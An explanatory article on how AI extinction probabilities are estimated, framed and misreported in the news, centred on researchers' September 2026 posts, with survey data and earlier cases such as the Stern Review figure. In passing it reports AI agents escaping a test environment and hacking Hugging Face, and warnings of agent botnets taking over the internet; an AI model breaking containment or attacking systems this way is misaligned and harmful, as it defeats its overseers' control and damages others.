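# Extinction probabilities in the news: how they are reported and what the public makes of them

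## What is an extinction probability, and where do the published numbers come from?

An extinction probability is a stated chance that every human will die by a given date, from a named cause or any cause. Scientists, philosophers and company executives have published such numbers for asteroids, nuclear war, engineered diseases and, most often in recent years, artificial intelligence. The figures run from less than one in a million to near certainty. Much of that spread is real disagreement, but some arises because people are estimating the chances of different events.

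"Existential risk", as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, covers extinction and also any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a worldwide dictatorship that never ends. A disaster that killed most people would not count if the survivors eventually recovered. "P(doom)" is the informal name for a person's estimate of the chance that AI leads to extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and each speaker decides what counts as comparable.

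### The five parts of a claim

A complete claim states the event, its cause, the time frame, who made the estimate, and how they reached it. Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), published some unusually careful estimates in 2023. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reprints two of them. Christiano gave a 20% probability to most humans dying within ten years of people building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% probability to humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within the same ten years.

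A reporter who doesn't name the event could give Christiano's p(doom) as either 20% or 46%. Neither is strictly an extinction probability, since "most humans" leaves survivors. The time frame matters just as much, because his ten years start only when somebody builds the AI. If a reader thinks there is an even chance of that happening by 2040, Christiano's 20% becomes a 10% chance that such AI arrives by 2040 and most people die within the following decade. A headline that gave the 20% without the condition would report twice that risk. His wording also leaves the cause of death fairly open, so a war fought with new weapons during those ten years would count, whoever started it.

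Most people who quote a p(doom) are far less specific about what they mean. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists four things the term can mean: AI kills everyone within five to ten years, AI kills everyone within 80 to 200 years, everyone dies shortly after the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most work), or everyone dies shortly after the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Someone could assign very different probabilities to the four. A reader replying to King imagined a conversation between two people who both think humanity will very probably lose control of its future without dying out. One reports a p(doom) of 90%, meaning loss of control, and the other reports 5%, meaning extinction. They think they disagree about what will happen, but they actually disagree about whether losing control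 is acceptable.

News reports can also credit an estimate to the wrong person. The most famous number of September 2026, a 10% chance that AI kills all humans within ten years, came from Evan Hubinger, who led alignment research at the AI company Anthropic. The Canadian newspaper L'Express credited it to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the company. Estimates can become outdated, too. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, put his p(doom) above 80% in 2023 and said it had been about 20% two years earlier.

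### Four ways to get a number

Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from records of past accidents. Humans have never gone extinct, so estimates based on frequency usually use the lifespans of other species instead. Mammal species in the fossil record have lasted roughly a million years on average, which works out to about a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction per century. That is a fair estimate for a mammal picked at random, but it doesn't account for humans living on every continent, which should lower their risk, or building nuclear weapons, which should raise it.

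*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), by the physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom, explains why Earth's survival for billions of years doesn't show that planet-destroying disasters are rare. Observers exist only in places that have escaped destruction, so they would see an unbroken record of survival even if planets were destroyed every few million years.

Tegmark and Bostrom used a physical model instead of a count. If planet-destroying catastrophes were common across the universe, observers should mostly find themselves on planets that formed early, before a catastrophe had had much time to occur, but Earth formed rather late. They used the ages of planets to calculate, at 99.9% confidence, a ceiling of one such catastrophe per billion years, or less than one chance in ten million per century. The ceiling applies to catastrophes that come from outside, such as a collapse of the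 physical vacuum, and not to any that people might cause. Astronomers also use a physical model to calculate the odds that a particular asteroid will hit Earth, based on its orbit.

Extinction from AI has no past cases to count and no agreed model, so researchers ask experts. AI Impacts, a research group, has put such questions to thousands of machine-learning researchers. A much smaller survey came from the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting of leading people in that field. In February 2026 its organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", and 59 of them agreed to have their answers published. The median (middle) answer was 25%. The mean was 34%, pulled up by high answers, including nine of 70% or more. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

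The median reflects the views of the people surveyed, most of whom already thought these risks were worth devoting their careers to. It also combines two outcomes, extinction and permanent disempowerment. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, so reporting the survey as "experts see a 25% chance of extinction" would misstate at least that answer.

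A survey of this kind collects subjective probabilities, numbers that express how strongly someone believes a thing will happen. As *What is "p(doom)"?* explains, a p(doom) of 20% does not mean that doom has occurred in 20% of comparable cases. A person may still have reasoned towards the number in steps. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in AI, arrived at about 20% in 2023 from several inputs, including a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade and a better-than-even chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn against humanity at scale. Those two multiply to a little over 25%, so something else in his reasoning must have lowered the figure.

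Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on machine learning, has given two estimates of the existential threat from AI. In June 2024, he said his own estimate was more than 50%, but that a figure taking account of the opinions of everybody he knew would be 10 to 20%. Both are legitimate because they are answers to different questions. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site gives only the first, labelled as his personal estimate.

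Hinton himself told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The article adds that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and the estimates it cites vary widely. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy says 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks doom is much less likely than nuclear holocaust. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, says Hinton's figure isn't based on research and calls such warnings harmful, according to Fakti.bg's *Джефри Хинтън*, a Bulgarian summary of an interview Hinton gave the *Guardian* in October 2026.

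In the same interview, Hinton defended giving a number. He said people would not board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, and that "the point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'*. That seems a reasonable but modest use of a number. It would justify saying 10% rather than 0.01%, but hardly 10% rather than 15%.

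Subjective probabilities can sometimes be checked against what happens. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on about one in ten of them. Extinction forecasts can't be checked this way. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to check the forecast. If a century passes without it, that doesn't show whether 1% or 20% was the better estimate, because both forecasts made survival the more likely outcome.

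### How "p(doom)" spread

The earliest known use of the term "p(doom)" is in a sceptical comment from May 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion site devoted to reasoning and the future of AI. Tim Tyler, a programmer, wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom). Tyler suspected attention-seeking, writing that "Doom sells", and gave the example of Martin Rees, the British astronomer, whose book *Our Final Century* had attracted notice with a probability of 0.5. The comment was about the end of the world in general, and the narrower sense of doom by AI came later. L'Express, drawing on a 2023 *New York Times* article, credits Yudkowsky with popularising the term.

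For about fourteen years, the term "p(doom)" stayed mostly among LessWrong's readers and AI researchers. Then OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Hinton left Google and began to warn about the technology in public, and hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The statement contained no number, but reporters found numbers in the researchers' conversations. *AI's dark in-joke* (ABC News Australia, 2023) reported in July that AI experts had been asking each other "What's your p(doom)?" It defined the term as a best guess, as a percentage, at the chance that AI turns on humanity, either by its own will or because people deploy it that way.

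By then, King complains, a high p(doom) had also become a badge of membership. Yudkowsky and Soares's site compares the way people in Silicon Valley swap figures to trading baseball cards. The term reached a mass audience only in September 2026, when, as Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely calculate the risk of human extinction. Axios explained that some researchers use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

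### Some well-known estimates

| Who | When | Figure | Event and cause | Time frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin Rees | 2003 | at least 50% | present civilisation does not survive, any cause | by 2100 |
| Toby Ord | 2020 | 1 in 6 | existential catastrophe, any cause | next 100 years |
| Toby Ord | 2020 | 1 in 10 | existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | next 100 years |
| Elon Musk | March 2024 | about 10–20% | AI ends humanity | none given |
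| Geoffrey Hinton | April 2025 | 10–20% | AI takes control | none given |
| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | a decade |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" with AI | none given |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | undated | above 95%, as others list it | AI catastrophe | none given |
| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | median 25%, mean 34% | extinction or permanent disempowerment | before 2100 |

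Rees wrote that our present civilisation had no better than a fifty-fifty chance of surviving the century, which is a much weaker claim than that the species has an even chance of dying out. In *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Ord estimated existential risk in Bostrom's sense, so his one in six includes futures in which people survive.

Musk's and Hinton's estimates are not independent, since each has cited his agreement with the other. Musk said at a conference in March 2024 that he probably agreed with Hinton about the 10 or 20%. A year later Hinton gave the same range and said he was in the unfortunate position of agreeing with Musk, as Fortune's *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub* reports. Hinton has also used the range for different events, AI taking over in the *Fortune* report and extinction over the coming decades in the *Guardian* interview.

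Hinton's September 2026 answer is the only one in the table about everyone dying within a fixed period, and that wording came from his interviewer. Victoria Derbyshire of the BBC asked whether he believed the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was greater than 10%. According to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026), Hinton replied that nobody knows how to estimate the chance and that 10% seemed not unreasonable, without saying "greater than".

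Amodei, who runs Anthropic, did not define the outcome he was estimating, and "really, really badly" could mean something well short of extinction. Yudkowsky's figure is the hardest to establish. Lists of p(doom)s put him above 95%, and Hinton has credited him with 99.999%, which the book's site rejects as "an insane degree of confidence". The site objects to single figures because someone who thinks the world cannot prevent catastrophe and someone who thinks it can but won't may both say 90%, though only the first is saying that effort would be useless. It argues for giving several probabilities, each assuming a different response from society.

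### Framing

Even a complete claim can be framed, meaning presented in a way that makes some aspects more prominent and so affects how people judge it. Media researchers often start from Robert Entman's 1993 account, in which a communicator frames an issue by selecting some aspects and making them stand out in a way that promotes a particular view of the problem, its causes or its remedy. They study which aspects journalists select and whether different selections lead audiences to judge the issue differently.

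Hinton's bus comparison is one way to frame the probability. Axios used a similar comparison when it asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. The same article notes that, inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. A reporter could also present the same estimate from Hinton's September answer as a 90% chance that AI will not have killed everyone by 2036.

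## How did one researcher's "more than 10%" become world news in September 2026?

The BBC asked Hinton whether the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was greater than 10%, a figure Evan Hubinger had posted on the social network X on the evening of 8 September 2026. Hubinger was replying to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic. Coxon's post gave a date, the end of the decade, but no probability, and Hubinger's probability was for the next ten years. Within two days, some reports had combined Coxon's date with Hubinger's number into "10% by 2030", which neither of them had claimed.

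### The two posts

Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. In his thread, which Hindustan Times reprinted in *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the technology's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He denied that the warning was a marketing stunt, and said that executives and senior researchers who sounded measured in the press were afraid in private.

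Most of the thread was about what the companies should do. Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed the stakes. He wrote that people at Anthropic had, but that they kept racing because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He was hopeful that American companies could agree to slow down together, and said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities.

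His sentence about extinction describes what other people believe, and it contains the word "could". Someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 90% might both agree with it.

Hubinger answered minutes later, according to Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* article. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He credited Anthropic with making every effort, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was "not clearly on track" to have one.

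In a second post he cited Anthropic's latest risk report and said that "the risk from present models is low". He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. In the report, published in August, Anthropic still called the risk low but said it was "less confident in this assessment" than before and saw early signs that progress might be accelerating, as International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* noted.

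Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems that people can't easily check, joined in the same evening. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly in the next few years, and that more senior employees tended to be more worried. He gave a third time frame, again without a probability, and included outcomes other than extinction.

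Hubinger's "more than 10%" covered the ten years after his post, to September 2036. Readers mistook it for the size of the risk Coxon had described, which was for the end of the decade. It was an easy mistake, because Hubinger began by agreeing with Coxon's claim and gave his own number straight afterwards.

### From X to television

The posts went up late on Tuesday in the United States, when it was already Wednesday in Europe, so news reports disagree about the day. HuffPost Greece's *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η ΑΙ να «σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* (2026), for example, embedded them with the date 9 September.

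Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune (2026). Axios counted over 110 million views of the resignation post, and by 10 September Fortune put the count above 150 million. One person can account for several views, so the number of readers may be smaller. Hubinger's first post had more than 10 million views, according to a BBC report that Gulf Daily News also carried.

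Coxon's post with the date had at least ten times the audience of Hubinger's post with the number. News editors preferred the number, which appeared in headlines from CBS News (*Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*), Tom's Hardware (*More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*) and the BBC. Many people who saw Coxon's post on X probably got Hubinger's figure from a headline.

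Television picked up the story within a day. On 9 September, PBS News Hour discussed Coxon's warning with a *Wall Street Journal* reporter in a seven-minute segment, *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026). CBS Evening News put Hubinger's words in a TikTok clip that drew hundreds of thousands of reactions, according to *Shut It Down* (2026), a report by the South African site Briefly News.

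Coxon gave interviews for the rest of the week. He told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction", because current models could damage infrastructure but could not outsmart people well enough to wipe them out. He also told the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, and told WIRED that his colleagues saw the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity". International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, which collected these remarks, described him as shortening his timeline. That is only partly right, because losing control of AI by the end of 2027 is a different event from everyone being dead by the end of the decade, and could happen well before it.

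Critics suspected that Coxon's posts were publicity ahead of Anthropic's planned stock market listing. Coxon replied that he had left two months before any of his equity vested and had nothing to gain from a higher valuation, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic declined to comment on the posts, but other researchers spoke publicly. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quoted Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that Wednesday, on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano had published careful percentages in 2023, but the warning Chivers quoted included none.

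The argument was not new. Fortune pointed out that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023, and thought the difference this time was the post's reach and the political moment. Events that summer had also prepared the public. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That month, more than 1,300 staff at AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Axios on 3 September that "we are just sailing in unknown waters", and three days later the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay urging extreme caution.

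Axios called the warning "vastly more explosive" once Hubinger backed it. That seems plausible. People are used to employees denouncing a company as they leave it, but Hubinger still headed the team responsible for the problem when he said publicly that the company had no plan for solving it.

### Amodei's answers

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded at length on Saturday 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, agreed limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first.

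Newspapers repeated the essay's warning about the Hugging Face attack. Amodei worried that in 6–12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Like Coxon's sentence, the warning had a date but no probability. It also described an event far short of extinction.

The Los Angeles Times reported in *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026) that Coxon's viral message had prompted Amodei's essay. Amodei himself said that the sudden acceleration since the summer and the Hugging Face attack had convinced him. OpenAI's leaders had been giving similar warnings a week earlier, so Coxon's post may have affected the timing of Amodei's essay more than its proposals.

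On the same day, CNN's Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, and what percentage he would put on it. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. He didn't give a percentage, although he had been willing to give one a year earlier, because he now thought a figure such as 10% "sounds like it's a roll of the dice". He said it was more useful to think of a fork. If the industry and the world took the right paths, the chance of disaster was very low, but if they took the wrong ones, it could be higher than 10%.

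A single figure like this is an average over the paths. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 2% if companies and governments cooperate and 30% if they don't, and that cooperation is as likely as not. The overall chance is then 16%, which is the right guide to how worried we should be today but describes neither future. On their site, Yudkowsky and Soares object to single figures for much the same reason, although they want the world to stop building superintelligence and Amodei does not. Amodei counts going too slowly among the wrong paths, because he thinks the wrong people would then control the technology.

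News outlets reported even this answer slightly differently. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that he used to talk in terms of overall probabilities because it was an easy way to express himself, and then spoke of "some chance" of things going wrong that was "not all that high". NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?* printed those last words as separate sentences, so they read as his present opinion. The Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong* ran them on after a comma, so they could equally be an example of how he used to talk.

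In November, Amodei (2026) returned to the point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejected the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, arguing that people's choices change the odds, and outlined principles for legislation.

### The political response

Altman agreed with Amodei's call for pacing and said OpenAI would also let in independent evaluators. He postponed OpenAI's stock market listing until 2027, citing safety. Elon Musk, who runs rival company xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* did not count this as an endorsement of Amodei's whole plan.

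President Donald Trump opposed an AI slowdown. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he told journalists at his resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, that whoever wins with AI wins. On Monday 14 September he wrote on social media that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX", and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He repeated the word "hoax" that day in a live phone call to Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies to slow down on their own if their unreleased models scared them.

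Not all Republicans sided with Trump. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was working with Democrats on a bill against the most catastrophic risks of AI, including its use in making biological weapons. Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton urged Democrats to treat AI as an acute national security problem. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already introduced a bill to ban superintelligence until a regulator set safety rules, arranged a briefing for senators. The newsletter writer Alberto recounted in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

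The reply on X was only one cause of the political response. Sanders's bill came before it, Thune was concerned about weapons, and politicians were also reacting to Amodei's essay and the summer's hacks. The administration did more than Trump's posts had suggested. By November, Amodei could point to a White House accord on superintelligence that favoured embedded evaluators, and to a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

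### What the reports kept and lost

A complete report of Hubinger's claim would say that a current Anthropic employee personally estimated a chance of "more than 10%" that AI will kill all humans in the next ten years, and that he considered the risk from present models low. Many reports included nearly all of this. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quoted both of his posts, including the caveats, and its only error was dating Coxon's thread to Sunday. The BBC included the figure, the period and the low present risk, and added that Hubinger had not explained how AI might wipe people out. Financial Express put the most stress on this being one man's view and not an official Anthropic forecast. Mint kept the two men's claims distinct by giving Coxon's date in its first paragraph and Hubinger's figure in the next.

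Read literally, the accurate headlines' "more than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'" is the chance that this outcome is possible. The oddity comes from Hubinger's own wording, because "it" in his second sentence refers to "AI could kill all humans". He almost certainly meant the chance that AI will kill everyone, and Axios and the *Los Angeles Times* reported it that way, as odds of human extinction.

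Other reports left out part of the claim. Tom's Hardware kept the number and the ten years but omitted the low risk from current models. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, dropped "more than", which turned a minimum into an estimate. The report's summary also added a condition, "without proper safeguards", which makes the claim much less alarming because a reader can assume the safeguards will be in place. Hubinger attached no such condition. His figure was for the world as he expected it to go, including any safety work by Anthropic and others.

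An Axios explainer weakened the figure instead. It opened by saying that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade. That is true of Hubinger's estimate, but it would also be true of the risk from an asteroid, or of an estimate a million times smaller than Hubinger's.

Some outlets made mistakes about who was speaking. L'Express credited the estimate to Coxon and, though it kept the ten years, also dropped the "more than". Briefly News quoted Hubinger correctly, with the right number and period, but called him a former employee and argued that his words carried weight because he was a former insider. He was still an employee, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) correctly reported.

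The most consequential error was in the date. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, a summary point at the top says that researchers put the chance of AI wiping out humanity "this decade" at more than 10%, while the article below correctly says "within the next decade". The first period ends in about three years and the second in ten. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), sent out the morning after the posts, also opened with "this decade", but there it was a fair summary of Coxon, with no number attached, and the full quotations followed immediately.

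The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, names the wrong speaker, gives the wrong date and omits "more than". The key points below it attribute the figure to Hubinger and give the right period. NDTV made the reverse mistake with the date, writing that Coxon had warned of a threat within the next decade and then quoting him as saying "by the end of the decade".

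A joking column in The Irish Times repeated the combined claim in full, though nobody had given that forecast. It asked why anyone should invest in a pension when there was a more than 10% chance of all humans being killed before the next football World Cup, in 2030. It credited this "specific forecast" to a "whistleblower" at Anthropic, a description that fits Coxon better than Hubinger. The column ended by reassuring readers that the odds of humans still existing by 2030 were almost 90%.

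A dozen or so reports are enough to identify mistakes but not to estimate how common each one was. Still, in both the *Los Angeles Times* and Chen's report, the wrong date is in a headline or summary and the right one is in the text. Writers have to fit two posts into one sentence in those short lines, and many readers see nothing else.

### The arithmetic of "by 2030"

Claims about different periods are easier to compare as yearly risks. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of surviving ten years is the chance of surviving one year raised to the tenth power. A 90% chance of surviving ten years therefore means a chance of about 98.95% each year, the tenth root of 0.9, so a 10% risk over ten years is about 1.05% a year. This is slightly more than 1% because humanity can only die out in a later year if it has survived the earlier ones.

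The same 10% squeezed into a shorter period needs a higher yearly risk:

| Version of the claim | Years from 8 September 2026 | Constant yearly risk | Ten-year risk at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% within the next decade | 10 | 1.05% | 10% |
| 10% by the end of 2030 | 4.3 | 2.4% | 22% |
| 10% by the 2030 World Cup | 3.75 | 2.8% | 24% |
| 10% by the end of 2029 | 3.3 | 3.1% | 27% |

Even if "by 2030" means by the end of 2030, the combined claim more than doubles the yearly risk. If the decade ends with 2029, as most people count decades, it nearly triples it. A steady risk of 1.05% a year adds up to about 4.4% by the end of 2030, so a reporter who assumed a constant risk and wanted a 2030 figure should have written "more than 4%". These figures are all minimums because Hubinger said "more than".

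Hubinger's caveats suggest, however, that he did not assume a constant risk. He thought the risk from present models was low and was worried about superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet. On that view, the yearly risk would be small now and rise steeply if AI systems began to improve themselves outside human control. If he expected that in 2028, much of his 10% could fall before the end of 2030, and the fused claim might not be far from his opinion. If he expected it in 2033, almost none of the 10% would fall before the end of 2030. The two posts don't show which he expected, only that his figure for 2030 cannot be higher than his figure for 2036.

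## How were earlier extinction numbers altered on the way to the headline?

The 10% that some reporters moved to 2030 was originally someone's estimate. But in 2016 The Atlantic told readers that they were more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash, using a yearly extinction risk that had been assumed rather than estimated. A team of economists had made that assumption ten years earlier to complete a calculation about climate change.

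### From an assumption to a headline

The Stern Review, a 2006 report for the British government on the costs of climate change, needed a discount rate, which sets how much less a harm counts the further in the future it falls. One reason to count distant harms a little less is that nobody may be alive to suffer them, so the review assumed that humanity had a 0.1% chance of dying out each year.

A future harm then counts in proportion to the chance that humanity still exists to suffer it. If the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%, so harm to people living then counts about nine-tenths as much as harm to people today. The same assumption implies a chance of about 9.5% that humanity dies out within the century.

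A rough figure was good enough for that purpose. If the team had assumed 0.01%, harm a century away would have counted 99% as much as harm today, instead of 90.5%. With either figure, the people of the next century matter almost as much as people alive now.

In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman (2016) traced what happened next. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, a long report from the Global Priorities Project, a group devoted to large-scale risks, stated that the Stern Review had "suggested a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year". Sandman calls "suggested" technically accurate but misleading, because the suggestion was purely hypothetical. The report repeated the sentence in a full-page pull-quote and added that, "if this estimate is correct", extinction is more than five times as likely as a car crash to kill a typical person.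 It thus presented the assumption as an estimate, though it kept an "if".

On 29 April 2016 The Atlantic ran Robinson Meyer's article "Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely". Its subtitle quoted the car-crash comparison from "a new report" but left out the "if". For the other half of the comparison, Meyer calculated that one person in 9,395 dies in a crash each year, or about 0.01%.

The arithmetic was correct. On those figures, extinction is more than nine times as likely as a crash to kill a person, so "more than five times" was cautious. Sandman noticed another sign of caution. The report defined a catastrophe as any event that kills at least a tenth of the world's people, and such an event must be more likely than one that kills everybody.

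However, the comparison depended almost entirely on the 0.1% annual figure. At 0.01% a year, extinction would be slightly less likely than a crash to kill a person. That change would reverse the headline but hardly affect the climate calculation. On the figure from mammal fossils, 1 in 10,000 per century, a crash would be about a hundred times more likely than extinction to kill a person.

### The correction

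A critic on Tumblr pointed out that the Stern Review had never presented 0.1% as an empirical estimate. The Global Priorities Project agreed, published errata with a link to the critique, and persuaded The Atlantic to rewrite its article. The magazine added a note saying that the earlier version had presented "an economic modeling assumption" as "a vetted scholarly estimate".

The note contained a new error, which Sandman pointed out. It gave the assumption as a ".01 chance" of extinction per year, when 0.1% is 0.001. Taken literally, that is a yearly risk of 1%, which compounds to a 63% chance of extinction within a century.

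Sandman wrote his analysis for Faye Flam, a journalist who wanted to write a Bloomberg News story about the misuse of the statistic. On 17 May, less than three weeks after Meyer's article, Bloomberg's editors dropped her story because they thought readers had lost interest in the original one.

Sandman also gave an older example of a model's output being reported as a forecast. In 2004 Marty Meltzer, a health economist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), entered assumptions about a fairly mild influenza pandemic into a computer program, which calculated 2 to 7.4 million deaths. News organisations widely reported this as the number of deaths the CDC "predicted" from bird flu.

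### What Sandman made of the comparison

Sandman thought the Global Priorities Project had done as much as anyone could reasonably expect to put things right, and that its argument still held without the number. People take precautions against car crashes although they know a crash is unlikely, so they could do the same for pandemics or nuclear war.

Flam pointed out that people are sometimes told they worry too much about big, frightening events, while The Atlantic was telling them the opposite. Sandman answered that people do both. "Awful" is a reason to take precautions and "unlikely" is a reason not to worry, but people find it hard to keep both in mind, so they focus on one and dispute or ignore the other. Which one they choose depends mostly on what he calls outrage, how much a risk upsets people regardless of the harm it is likely to do. He compares a hazard that kills 50 anonymous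 people a year across a country with one that has a one-in-ten chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 people in the next decade. Both cause 50 expected deaths a year, but people will probably accept the scattered deaths and certainly won't accept the threat to the neighbourhood.

By that reasoning, extinction should upset people far more than car crashes do. Sandman thought several things stopped this from happening. Some people can't bear the fear and go into denial. Others think nothing can prevent the disaster, or don't see it as their job to try. Many round a very small chance down to zero. He doubted that a better number would help much, because even if it were indisputable, many readers would reason that a catastrophe bigger than any they had heard of must be extremely unlikely.

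### "Half of AI researchers"

The claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction has a firmer basis than the car-crash comparison, because it comes from answers people gave in a survey. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. Between June and August 2022, 738 of them (17%) replied, some only in part. AI Impacts told them in the questionnaire that many questions involved substantial uncertainty and asked for their "current best guesses".

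Three of the questions mentioned extinction:

- **The long-run question** told people to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".
- **The general question** asked for the probability that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".
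- **The control question** asked for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause that same outcome.

AI Impacts gave the general and control questions to different random groups, so nobody answered both. It repeated all three questions with far more people in October 2023 and added a version of the general question limited to the next 100 years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of both years for comparison.

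| Question | Answers in 2022 | Median (mean) | Answers in 2023 | Median (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run, "extremely bad" | 559 | 5% (14%) | 2,704 | 5% (9%) |
| General | 149 | 5% (15.7%) | 1,321 | 5% (16.2%) |
| Control | 162 | 10% (20.5%) | 661 | 10% (19.4%) |
| General, next 100 years | – | – | 655 | 5% (14.4%) |

The line about half of researchers could have come from either of two 2022 results. On the long-run question, 48% of people gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. On the control question, the median was 10%, so about 80 of the 162 people answered 10% or more. A careful version based on the control question would be that about half of the 162 researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance that people would lose control of AI and either die out or be permanently disempowered. The short version replaces 162 people with a whole profession, changes "at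 least 10%" to "10%", and drops the disempowerment. It also leaves out the quarter of people who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 0%.

The survey had a large audience. AI Impacts' list of notable citations includes five pieces from the New York Times alone, one headlined "A.I. Is Being Built by People Who Think It Might Destroy Us". When AI Impacts repeated the long-run question in 2023, the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, so anyone who still says "half" must be relying on the control question.

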